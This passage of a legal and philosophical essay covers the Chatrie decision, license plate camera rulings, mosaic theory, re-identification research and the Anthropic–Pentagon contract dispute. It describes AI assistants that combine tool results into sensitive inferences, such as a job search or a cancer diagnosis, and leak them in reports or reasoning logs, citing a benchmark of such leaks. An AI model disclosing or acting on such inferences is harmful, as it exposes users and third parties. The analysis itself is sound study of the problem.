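Those photographs have become the main test of what *Chatrie* means. Automated license plate readers, of which Flock Safety is the best-known supplier, photograph passing vehicles and upload the results to searchable servers. Police can often search other agencies' cameras as well as their own, and can search by description, such as a dark SUV with a damaged rear bumper. The car is on a public road, as in *Knotts*, and the driver neither creates the record nor thinks of it as a journal. A driver who objects must therefore argue either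 that the sightings together amount to a search or that the network's reach is too broad.

Before *Chatrie*, drivers who challenged license plate cameras nearly always lost. In *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026), a federal court in Virginia noted that courts had "almost uniformly" found that photographing plates or querying the database was not a search. Norfolk had 176 Flock cameras in 75 clusters. The judge found this too limited to track people's movements comprehensively, according to *Judge dismisses case alleging use of Flock cameras in Virginia city* (2026), a summary by the campaign site Ban the Cams.

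Other judges counted sightings. Techdirt's *Federal Court Says Three Hits From Flock ALPR Cameras Isn't Enough* describes a Virginia ruling that three were too few. The blog post *N.D.Ohio* quotes a federal judge in northern Ohio who compared the case with earlier ones. Police had two images in one earlier case, five or six results in another, about two dozen snapshots over ten weeks in a third, and 106 results from 33 locations in a case that lasted four and a half months. The judge denied the motion to exclude the evidence, but warned that the record was a "qualitative leap" beyond most earlier cases and that such evidence is at risk without a warrant. Counting sightings is a direct use of the mosaic theory, and it raises the problem of where to set the threshold, as Kerr predicted.

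The first major break came on October 1, 2026, when Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, threw out the evidence in a methamphetamine case against Melisa Kyle (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*). A Tulsa County deputy had seen Kyle's car change lanes without signaling. Because it had a California plate, he searched Flock's national database and found about 50 sightings in several states over the past month. He stopped the car, questioned Kyle about her travels, searched the vehicle and found the drugs. Hill cited *Chatrie* repeatedly. She answered the argument that cars are in plain view by saying that phones also move through public places.

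Hill's reasoning mixes the two readings. She made an argument about reach when she stressed that the system collects information about every passing vehicle and provides it on demand. But she also objected to cataloging someone's whereabouts "over an extended period of time", and required a warrant only for some searches. Kagan had refused to make a search depend on duration or on what it finds. A deputy who types in a plate number does not know whether the system will return fifty sightings or none. If the need for a warrant depends on that number, he can't tell whether he needed one until after he has looked. If the number is irrelevant, then retrieving even one sighting from a large enough network is a search, and Hill did not go that far.

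Other judges have since ruled the opposite way. Sanders (2026) reports in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* that in November Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, called Hill's reasoning unpersuasive and refused to exclude plate-reader evidence. Lewis relied on the old rule about public roads. Frank (2026) reports in *Courts Are Undecided As To Whether Police Need Warrants For Flock Camera* that a court in Ohio also ruled that police need no warrant for such data. The Fifth Circuit heard arguments on the question in October, and the Norfolk case is on appeal.

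Commentators are just as divided. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, argues that recent federal and state cases suggest the cameras are unconstitutional. Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* replies that *Chatrie* never mentions plate readers, and that Google's records tracked people continuously and into their homes. That difference is real, because a fixed camera misses everything between one pole and the next. But a network with more cameras misses less, so Flock's argument gets weaker as it sells more of them.

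A court could limit an old precedent by asking whether the reasons behind it still hold. John Wrench, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, which brought the Norfolk case, makes a general argument of this kind in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wrench on Chatrie and the Roberts Court's New Katz* (2026). He thinks *Chatrie* confirms that older privacy precedents extend to new settings only as far as their rationales fit certain founding-era principles. If he is right, a judge could still apply *Knotts* to the beeper but not to a national database.

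Kerr expects something less subtle. In the lecture, which Stanford Law School later released as *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*, he argued that judges have two coherent choices, to treat the cameras as always a search or as never one on public roads. He sees no good rule in between, though most people would prefer one. If courts limited the number of cameras, each town could stay just under the limit. A rule that combining data from different cameras is a search would be hard to apply. Kerr's 2012 objections were similar, but here they apply to what the police could have taken rather than what they took. Under that test, judges would no longer have to decide how long surveillance must last to be a search, but they would still have to decide how big a database must be.

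### Pole cameras and planes

The highest court in Massachusetts faced that question before *Chatrie*, in *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020). The police had used four license plate readers on the two bridges to Cape Cod. The court relied on the mosaic theory by name. It held that four readers in those places revealed too little to amount to a search, but that using enough readers in enough places would be a search, though it did not say how many.

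In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the full Fourth Circuit considered a program of planes that photographed most of Baltimore during the day. People appeared as dots, and each track broke off at night. The court still held that using the images was a search, because the police could identify people by connecting tracks from different days and comparing them with other information. The judges took into account what the police could infer from several sources, and the program's broad reach made those inferences possible. The Norfolk appeal goes to the same court.

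A pole camera watches only one place, often the front of a suspect's house, and typically only from the time the police install it. Anyone walking past can see the same thing for a minute, so the objection is to the months of watching, which can show who visits and when the house is empty. In a 2022 case discussed in a 2023 Harvard Law Review comment, *United States v. Moore-Bush*, the full First Circuit considered long-term surveillance of this kind. The judges divided evenly on whether it was a search and decided the case on other grounds. *Chatrie* helps both sides a little. A defendant can quote Kagan's remark that protection applies even before an intrusion goes too far. The government can answer that a pole camera is no all-encompassing database, and that the remark applies only once something is a search. The defendant probably still has to count the months together to show that the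 surveillance was a search.

### Records of different kinds

All these cases concern where people or cars were. A detective might instead want to learn that an employee may be leaving for a competitor, as the assistant inferred in the expense-report example. Under *Miller*, the restaurant charge is still unprotected. The calendar entry would probably need a warrant, since Kagan named calendars among the things people reasonably view as their own, and the contact card looks similar. Whether the search for "non-compete validity" is protected is among the questions Alito listed as open.

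*Chatrie* might thus protect the employee by protecting some of the individual pieces of information. Like *Jones* and *Carpenter*, it provides no method for adding up the unprotected pieces. Kagan's footnote is even a reason not to add them up, because if two six-hour blocks of the same data are hard to total, a bank statement and a photograph of a car are harder.

Under the second reading, a judge could treat a company that holds someone's searches, payments and location as keeping a single all-encompassing database, so that taking any part of it is a search. This would extend the mosaic theory's protection to mixed records without a court having to count how much data was taken. Kagan did not go that far, and Alito warned of roughly this outcome.

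### Access that stays open

None of this is law for AI assistants, because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government and the employee in the expense-report example chose to connect the accounts. But Kagan's point about the database is a fairly good analogy for an agent with standing access. If we judge the assistant by what it could reach, rather than by what it took in the four small calls on record, the concern begins earlier, when the employee first left all four sources open to it.

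In *Chatrie*, the police had to go through Google, which insisted on narrowing the list from 19 users to nine. An agent with standing access selects the data itself, and the services behind its tools will usually return whatever its permissions allow.

The analogy has limits. Broad access makes an assistant useful as well as risky, and its user, unlike a suspect, wants it to find things. Access alone also reveals nothing to the manager. A rule based on access would run into Kerr's difficulty, since almost any helpful assistant has access to a great deal and it is hard to say how much is too much.

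## When does combining harmless facts become a harm?

Even outside the law of searches, the assistant in the expense-report example may have wronged someone. A skeptic could say that it did not, and argue as follows:

1. The assistant may know each of the facts it read.
2. Anyone who may know certain facts may reason from them.
3. So the assistant may know whatever conclusion those facts support.

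Sentelle's dissent about GPS tracking made much the same reasonable argument. If a colleague sees the employee at lunch with a recruiter and later overhears a question about non-competes, nobody thinks the colleague needs permission to wonder whether the employee is leaving.

One weakness of the skeptic's argument is its unstated premise that permission to know each of several facts is permission to know them together. Suppose a banker who sits on a public health board is allowed to see the bank's list of borrowers and the board's list of cancer patients. The banker compares the two lists and calls in the loans of everyone on both. Few people would accept the defense that the banker was entitled to see each list.

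The skeptic can reasonably reply that the banker broke the terms of the patient list, which the board supplied for public health work, so we don't need a separate rule about combining facts. The same reply works for the expense report, since an assistant can list someone's expenses without reading their search history. If every case were like these, enforcing the limits on each source would be enough.

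But some tasks need every source. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to claim back last month's business taxi fares. The assistant needs the mailbox for the taxi receipts, the calendar to see what each trip was for, and the contact list to match addresses to clients. The receipts show a ride to the same address every Tuesday, the calendar has Tuesday mornings blocked out as private, and the contact list gives the address as a cancer clinic. The assistant has used each source for its proper purpose, and it can finish the task by claiming only the client trips. If it adds a note explaining why it left out the Tuesday fares, it tells the finance department that the employee is probably having cancer treatment.

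The second premise is hard to reject when applied to people, because a rule against drawing conclusions would forbid thinking. It is easier to reject for an agent, which a company builds and configures for a purpose. Even if we accept both premises, they show only that the assistant may know the conclusion, not that it may save it, act on it or send it to the manager.

### Two facts that reveal nothing alone

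Together, facts can reveal something about a secret even when no single one of them does, as a small example proves.

A clinic tests people for a condition that half of them have. It hands each patient a card, picked at random, that explains what the colors blue and green will mean for that patient. Later it texts the patient one of the two colors. There are four equally likely cases:

| Card | Text | Does the patient have the condition? |
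|---|---|---|
| Blue means yes, green means no | Blue | Yes |
| Blue means yes, green means no | Green | No |
| Blue means no, green means yes | Blue | No |
| Blue means no, green means yes | Green | Yes |

Someone who sees only a blue text could be looking at the first case or the third, so the chance that the patient has the condition is still 50%. The chance is also 50% for someone who finds only the card, but someone who has both knows whether the patient has the condition.

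Information theory gives this an exact form. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If H(S) is the uncertainty about a secret S, and H(S|X) is the uncertainty that remains after learning X, then the information X provides about S is

I(S; X) = H(S) − H(S|X).

Here H(S) is 1 bit. The card alone removes none of that uncertainty, so it provides 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and so does the text alone. Together they remove all of it, so they provide 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The result doesn't depend on the condition being common. If only 10% of patients had it, the initial uncertainty would be about 0.47 bits, and the card and the text would still provide nothing separately but remove all of it together.

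This shows that checking facts one at a time cannot protect a secret, because a filter looking for health information would correctly find none in either the card or the text. It does not refute the skeptic's main argument, which is about permission.

In everyday cases, each fact usually reveals a little by itself. Suppose 5% of a company's employees are looking for another job, and that they are ten times as likely as their colleagues to have lunch with a competitor's recruiter and ten times as likely to search for information about non-competes. If the two behaviors are otherwise unrelated, Bayes' rule implies that either fact alone raises the chance that an employee is looking from 5% to 34%, and both together raise it to 84%. I(S; X) is above zero for each fact, but neither alone would convince a careful reader, while both together might well do so.

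The expense report contains both patterns. The lunch and the search each add some evidence. The calendar entry and the contact card are more like the clinic's text and card, because "Jason M." means little to a stranger until the contact card identifies him as a recruiter.

### Sex, birth date and ZIP code

The best-known example involves hospital records, which many American states collected in the 1990s with each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex but no name. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, describes buying the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. It contained the same three facts along with each voter's name and address. If only one person had a given combination, anyone with both lists could match that person's name to their diagnosis.

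To estimate how many Americans have a unique combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex, we can count the possibilities. With 365 birthdays, a lifespan of 76 years and two sexes, there are 365 × 76 × 2 = 55,480 combinations within each ZIP code. In 1990, the United States had 29,343 ZIP codes for 248 million people, or about 8,500 people in each on average. That is more than six combinations per person, so most people probably had one to themselves. Sweeney estimated that 87% did.

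Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, found lower figures of 63% for the 2000 census and 61% for the 1990 census. Golle could not explain the gap but suspected that it came partly from the 1990 census, which did not tabulate its full data by ZIP code.

Sweeney's counting rule probably explains some of it too. She divided each ZIP code into age groups, and counted everyone in a group as likely to be unique if the group had no more people than possible combinations of birth date and sex. But some people in a group will share a birthday by chance, which Golle allowed for. If n people in a ZIP code have the same sex and year of birth, Golle's formula implies that each has a (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹ chance of sharing a birthday with none of the others. That chance is 87% for 50 people but only 37% for 365 people, all of whom Sweeney's rule would count as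 likely to be unique. The 63% figure is therefore safer to use.

The result depends heavily on the birthday. Golle found that ZIP code, sex and year of birth single out only 0.2% of people. Adding the month raises this to 4.2%, and adding the day raises it to 63%. Yet a birthday is rarely secret, and on its own it only narrows the search to several hundred thousand people.

We can also measure identifying information in bits, each of which halves the number of candidates. Cook estimates in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* that the three facts provide 29.7 bits, slightly more than the 28 to 29 needed to pick one person out of the U.S. population. They still don't identify everyone, because people cluster by age and place. Golle found the most anonymity among people aged about 20, many of whom live in college towns with many others their age.

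Even when a person's combination of facts is unique, someone still has to find a second list with the person on it to name them. Sweeney and her team later tried to name volunteers who had shared their DNA data for research. Of the 579 volunteers who had given all three facts, the team named 241, or 42% (Schneier, 2013, *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*). The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames.

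### The exact definition

Qiao and colleagues give their three conditions for AI assistants in a more exact form. Let I be the user's instruction, let o₁ to o_N be the tool returns, and let S be a conclusion about the user. Write ⊢ for "supports with high confidence" and ⊬ for "does not". A mosaic inference, as we can call it, then meets these conditions:

- S belongs to a set of sensitive conclusions that the researchers fixed in advance.
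- No single return is enough: (I, {oᵢ}) ⊬ S for every i.
- Some set M of two or more returns is enough: (I, M) ⊢ S.

The expense report meets all three conditions. A job search is sensitive, no single tool result is enough to show one, and the calendar, contact card and search history together are enough. The restaurant charge, which the expense report needed most, adds the least to the inference because it only confirms that the lunch took place.

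The researchers set a stricter standard for the test cases in their benchmark, where every return in the smallest sufficient set must also contain something the task requires. The expense report fails this standard because the task required nothing from the search history. The taxi case would meet it and is therefore the better answer to the skeptic, since nobody can blame the harm on a source the assistant had no reason to open.

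The definition leaves out some cases people might expect it to cover. Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, describes a test in which GPT-4 read a post by someone who kept getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn". The model correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that maneuver. It drew this inference from a single source, so the case fails the second condition.

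The 28 days of GPS data in *Maynard* could also fail to meet the definition. If a tool returned the whole log in one call, that single return would be enough to reveal the driver's habits. The definition counts tool returns, not facts, so whether something qualifies as a mosaic inference can depend on how a programmer divided up the data. An agent could read the same messages and reach the same conclusion with two mailbox tools, yet the inference could qualify if the tool returned one message at a time and not if it returned the whole mailbox.

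The definition also doesn't require S to be true, and it doesn't settle whether anyone has done wrong. In their experiments, Qiao and colleagues count a leak only when the final answer states or clearly implies a conclusion that the task did not need. This treats the final answer as the point where the wrong happens, but it could happen at other points.

### Six places to look for the wrong

An agent's work can go wrong at six steps: access, combination, inference, storage, disclosure and use.

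In the expense report example, the assistant opened a search history it didn't need, and we could object to that even if the history had been empty. But unnecessary access can't be the whole problem, because the assistant that claimed the taxi fares needed everything it opened.

An agent combines facts whenever two tool results are in the same context window. This happens in almost any useful task, so combining facts is hard to call wrong in general. The banker's comparison of the two lists seems wrong at this step because the lists came from two jobs that the banker should have kept separate.

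Inference is a further step, since a model can have two tool results in its context and never connect them. Ogbogu would have regulators look even earlier, at what a model is capable of inferring, and would require companies to audit that capability. An audit seems reasonable, but limiting the capability itself would make assistants much less useful, because an assistant that can't connect a calendar to a contact list can't do much else.

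A mosaic inference can be harder to detect once the assistant has stored it. Suppose the assistant infers that the user may be leaving the company and saves a note of this to its memory, and another task retrieves the note a month later. The conclusion now comes from a single source, so it no longer meets the definition of a mosaic inference, and a safeguard that checks only for combinations would miss it. The note may also omit the evidence behind the conclusion, so nobody can see how weak that evidence was.

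Disclosure is the clearest wrong in the expense report, because the manager learned something the employee had not chosen to share. But a conclusion can hurt someone even if nobody discloses it. The banker told nobody about the cancer patients but used what the lists revealed. An assistant in a personnel department could likewise drop the employee from a training course without giving a reason.

It is sometimes better to prevent a wrong before the step where it happens. Someone who thinks that only disclosure wrongs the employee can still favor closing off the search history to make disclosure less likely.

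### Three ways to judge

The legal scholar Daniel Solove sees a privacy problem in combining facts about a person, well before anyone discloses them. In *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, Solove (2005) mapped sixteen related privacy problems, grouped under collection, processing, dissemination and invasion, and rejected the search for a single definition of privacy. He listed aggregation under processing. In a passage quoted in Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, he explains that aggregated information can reveal "new facts about a person that she did not expect" others to know.

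Solove gives two main reasons why a file can do harm even if nobody leaks it. The first is the holder's power over the person it describes. In a TeachPrivacy post about his early work (2024), he compares that person to the defendant in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is helpless before an organization that holds a vast dossier and handles it carelessly. The second, which he argues in *Against Privacy Essentialism* (2026), is that surveillance discourages people from lawful reading, speech and association. An employee who knows that an assistant connects searches with lunches might stop looking up employment law, even if the assistant never tells anyone.

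This does not make all aggregation wrong. Solove says that a policy on surveillance should weigh its benefits against its problems, and his account of aggregation seems to imply the same approach. On this reading, combining someone's data always has a downside, but the benefits may outweigh it.

Angel and Calo, in *Distinguishing Privacy Law*, object that Solove's approach gives no useful way to decide what counts as a privacy problem or what to do when values conflict. Solove replies that narrow definitions do more damage, because courts and legislators then ignore real harms that don't fit. That is a good reply for a legislature, which has time to study a problem and balance the interests, but it is less help to an agent that has to decide whether to include a sentence in a report.

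Contextual integrity offers a more definite test, which is whether a flow of information breaks the norms of its setting. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, compares a flow with those norms on five points: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle, or the terms on which the information passes. When the assistant reports the employee's restaurant charge to the manager on the understanding that the company will repay it, the flow fits the norms of expense reports. Changing only the type of information, to a possible job search, would break those norms. Sending that same information to the employee's own lawyer instead may be acceptable.

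Nissenbaum says the crucial question is whether norms for raw data are sufficient for what others infer from it. They plainly aren't in the case of the expense report. The simplest solution is to treat the inference as its own type of information and ask whether this recipient should get it.

Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, points out that the test has a second stage, in which a flow that departs from the norms may still pass if it serves broader moral and political values or the purposes of the context. Diamantis expects this stage to favor companies in court, because they can afford to argue at length that their new uses of data serve some good purpose. AI assistants raise a similar concern, because the company that sells an assistant also decides what its instructions say about ordinary expectations, and it has an interest in defining them broadly.

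A third view is that only consequences count. Solove (2007), in *I've Got Nothing to Hide*, describes and rejects a crude version, in which there is no harm unless someone discovers a shameful secret. A better version would count every bad effect, including lost jobs, refused loans, harassment and distress. Brookings' *Databuse* gives this view some support. It suggests that we discuss our data trails in terms of privacy only because privacy is the closest value we have to the one we want to protect, and its title points to abuse as an alternative.

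Measuring harm by its consequences explains why revealing a cancer diagnosis is worse than revealing a taste for sushi. But this view has trouble with disclosures that happen to turn out well. If the manager reads the report and offers the employee a raise, there may be no bad effect, yet most people would still say that the assistant should have kept quiet. How far this view differs from Solove's depends on what counts as an effect. If anxiety and self-censorship count, the two disagree mainly about files that the subject never hears of and nobody uses.

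### Four hard cases

The three views give these answers in cases where the wrong is less obvious than in the expense report:

| Case | Aggregation as a harm | Broken norms | Consequences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent infers something and says nothing | A cost already | Usually no breach | No harm unless the agent acts on it |
| The agent tells only the person concerned | A small cost, and notice may help | Usually no breach | Depends on the news and how the person takes it |
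| The agent sends others a false conclusion | A cost, made worse by distortion | Breach if a true one would be | Possibly severe |
| The agent works for a fraud investigator or journalist | A cost to weigh against the benefit | No breach within the role | Depends on the balance |

The views disagree most about an agent that infers something but doesn't disclose it. Nissenbaum's test applies to information that passes from one party to another, and here none seems to. But agents often record inferences that they leave out of their answers. Qiao and colleagues compared the written reasoning of several models with their final answers, and in 440 of 4,000 cases the sensitive conclusion appeared only in the reasoning. If the developer or the employer can read that reasoning, they are recipients, and Nissenbaum's test applies to the log as it would to a report. The agent may also act on what it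 has inferred. On the consequences view, an undisclosed inference is harmless only if it neither persists nor influences later decisions.

Telling only the person concerned looks much safer. The assistant could warn the employee that a draft hints at a job search and ask whether to remove the hint. Solove's taxonomy supports this, because another of his sixteen problems is exclusion, the failure to give people notice of their records and a say in them. The news can still do damage. Someone may not want to learn from a shopping assistant that their purchases suggest an illness, especially on a screen that other people can see. Telling the employee also leaves Jason M. uninformed, though the conclusion is partly about him.

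Combining facts can harm someone even when it exposes no secret. In the calculation above, an employee with both the lunch and the search had an 84% chance of looking for a job, so an agent that reported every such employee would be wrong about 16 in every 100. Those 16 could lose a promotion despite having no secret to expose, which the crude view about skeletons would not count as a harm. The norm test does count it, and we can apply the test without knowing who the 16 are, because a manager should not get this kind of conclusion from an expense report whether or not it is true.

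A false label may matter even before anyone sees it. The credit agency TransUnion wrongly marked people as terrorists in their credit files. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court found no concrete injury to those whose files the agency had not yet sent to anyone. Solove and the law professor Danielle Citron replied that the Court had overlooked other harms. People can lose loans or jobs because of errors in a file, and it is reasonable to be distressed by such a label. Judged strictly by its consequences, the unsent label is more a risk of harm than a harm, though the risk is serious.

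Investigators and journalists raise the opposite difficulty, because their job is to combine facts that the subject would rather keep apart. Suppose an insurer's investigator has an agent compare a back injury claim with the published results of a marathon. The claimant will not like it, but anyone who files a claim can expect the insurer to check it. If the same search suggests that the claimant is having an affair, the investigator's role gives the agent no reason to include that. A journalist who connects an official's votes to a relative's company has a similar defense. The official never agreed to the disclosure, but the press exists partly to expose conflicts of interest, and the second stage of Nissenbaum's test allows for that.

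All three views can approve of such work, but they require the agent to know things it may not know. To apply the norm test, it has to know who the user is, and a stalker can claim to be a journalist. To judge the consequences, it also has to predict what the user will do with the result.

The norm test is still the most usable of the three for an agent deciding what to put in a message. The agent usually knows the task and the recipient, and can ask if it doesn't. It doesn't need to know whether its conclusion is true or how the manager will react. Solove's account is more useful for choices people make before the task starts, such as how many accounts to connect and how long the agent should remember what it finds. Thinking about consequences mainly helps in deciding how cautious to be, since a mistake about an illness can do far more harm than a mistake about a lunch.

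The views can also disagree when breaking a norm would help someone. Suppose an assistant works out from pharmacy orders and a calendar that its user is taking two medicines that are dangerous together. Emailing the user's doctor without asking may help the user greatly, but it breaks the norm that patients decide what to tell their doctors. The assistant can avoid most of this conflict by telling the user first. It has no such option when compiling a file on a stranger, who may never learn that the file exists.

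## Whom does the law restrain when an agent does the combining?

The Fourth Amendment restrains only governments and people acting for them. After *Chatrie*, a detective needs a warrant to get two hours of an employee's phone location from Google, but a manager can have an agent comb through years of the same employee's public posts without one. Any protection against the manager has to come from a statute or from tort law, under which one private person can sue another for a wrong. Those rules differ so much that a company may break the law by compiling a file that a neighbor could compile legally.

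### Data the government buys

The constitutional rule has a large gap even for governments. In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the police ordered a company to hand over data. Federal agencies also buy data from brokers, which gather records from apps, websites, credit bureaus and public files and sell profiles of individuals. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, agencies interpret *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant when they compel a company to produce records, but not when they buy them.

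Federal agencies buy large amounts of location data. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT, cites a memo in which the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its analysts needed only internal approval to search that data. U.S. Special Operations Command bought a product that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see every tracked device inside it, and follow any of them elsewhere. The police in *Chatrie* used a warrant to get much the same information from Google.

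No federal statute clearly fills the gap. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires a warrant, court order or subpoena when agencies demand some data from communications and remote computing services, but it doesn't cover data brokers. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House of Representatives passed it in 2024, but the Senate never took it up.

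A 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, cited in the ACLU and CDT filing, lists several reasons why *Carpenter* might not cover data purchases. For example, intelligence work may be a special need that excuses the lack of a warrant, or the seller may be able to consent to the sale. The consent argument depends on who owns the data. Under *Miller*, a bank can presumably share its own records, but a broker's consent counts for less if location history belongs to the user, as Kagan and Gorsuch each suggested in *Chatrie*.

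The government can also argue that anyone with enough money can buy the same records, and that police don't normally need a warrant to see what the public can see. The argument is reasonable for a newspaper but weaker for a log of a person's movements, since hardly anyone who installs a weather app expects a stranger to buy that log. *Chatrie* did not settle the question.

### Is analysis a search?

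Suppose an agency has lawfully obtained tax files, purchased location data and saved public posts. It then has an AI agent read them together and write a profile of one person. The agency has collected no new data, so it is unclear whether it has conducted a search.

Under the traditional view, combining lawfully obtained data is not a search, just as two agencies could pool location data they had each obtained lawfully. But some cases point the other way. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court required a warrant to look through a suspect's phone even though police had lawfully seized it.

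A closer example comes from Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies also collected Americans' messages with those foreigners, and analysts could later query the stored messages for a particular American. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned that such a query should count as a separate Fourth Amendment event and must itself be reasonable. A trial judge later found that warrantless queries in the same case had violated the amendment.

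Section 702, which let agencies collect messages, expired in June 2026 because Congress did not act, as CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported. It was still lapsed on August 20, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026). The lapse does not by itself settle what agencies may do with the messages they already have.

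The *Hasbajrami* approach has the practical advantage that an officer knows when a query is about to happen and can ask for a warrant before typing a name. It works less well for open-ended questions. Just Security gives the example of an analyst who asks a language model who in a dataset is likely to take part in a protest against ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. The question names nobody, but the model has to assess everyone in the dataset to answer it. An agent might also make hundreds of small queries, none of them suspicious, and connect the results in its context window without any further query. A court would then face Kerr's problem of deciding which queries to group together.

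Congress has occasionally regulated the combining of records directly. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits when a federal agency can disclose its records about a person. A 1988 amendment requires a written agreement before agencies compare computerized records to check who qualifies for federal benefits, and agencies must generally verify a match before cutting off anyone's benefits. The amendment exempts many law enforcement and intelligence matches, so it would not help much against the profile described above. But it shows that legislators can regulate the act of combining records, provided they specify which records and for what purpose.

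### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic fought over this gap in the law in a contract dispute. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to a court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts, and on February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

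Anthropic's chief executive refused, arguing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the government can lawfully buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations, and that AI can turn "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life". Amodei was citing the mosaic effect as the reason for a contract term. He supported using Claude for lawful foreign intelligence and accepted that the department could choose other contractors.

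The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, answered that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and wanted to use Claude "for all lawful purposes" (AP). He also said the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*). Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, argued that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*).

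Parnell said mass surveillance was illegal, and Amodei said some of it was legal. Both can be right if they mean different things by surveillance. Just Security reports that the Pentagon does not count its purchases of commercial data as mass domestic surveillance. If so, a contract for "any lawful use" would let the Pentagon use Claude to analyze that data, which is what Amodei objected to. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon does not explicitly forbid such analysis either.

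None of this proves that the Pentagon planned to do it. Owen Daniels, a Georgetown University analyst quoted in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), thought it unlikely given the restrictions in American law. Anthropic's own limit was not entirely clear. The ACLU and CDT supported the company in court but noted reports that it had not objected to using Claude on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which may include Americans' messages.

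On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Claude a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a product from its systems and its contractors' work. The department had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27 a federal judge in California set aside one designation. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the judge found the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. AFPI, a think tank, sided with the department. In its statement, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

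The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions at length. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and so could stop it from doing work the department considers authorized. He assumed that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that motive was irrelevant under the statute. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on use.

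On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

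The case is about procurement, whatever the full court decides. Neither court ruled on whether an agency may have an AI model analyze data it has bought. A supplier's terms are a weak safeguard for privacy because they last only as long as the government wants that supplier, and in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies for "lawful operational use". The government's complaint also has some merit, since a company can rewrite its terms whenever it likes and no voter chose them, but that is a better argument for setting limits by statute than for having none.

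### Purpose and inference in Europe

European law restrains companies much more than American law does. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organization to have a legal basis for each use of personal data. Under its purpose limitation rule, an organization that collects data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. To judge compatibility, it has to consider how closely the purposes are related, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, and how the new use might affect the person.

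This rule is the closest current law comes to regulating mosaics, because it requires a justification for using a record for a new task, even if the record is harmless. An employer that kept search logs for security and let an agent read them for expense reports would struggle to justify that use. The rule offers less protection in the taxi case, where the task needed every source.

The GDPR also defines profiling, as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person's life, such as work performance, health or movements. Profiling isn't banned, but people can object to some of it. Article 22 also gives them a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. A manager who reads an agent's note and then denies someone a promotion could say that a human decided, but that defense has limits. In a 2023 case about the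 German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be a solely automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

The strictest rules cover special categories of data, including health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, which an organization may process only under listed exceptions such as explicit consent. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned the head of a publicly funded organization in Lithuania, who was required to file a declaration of interests that named his partner. An ethics commission published such declarations online. Although names are not a special category, the court held that publishing a partner's name counted as processing sensitive data because readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation from it.

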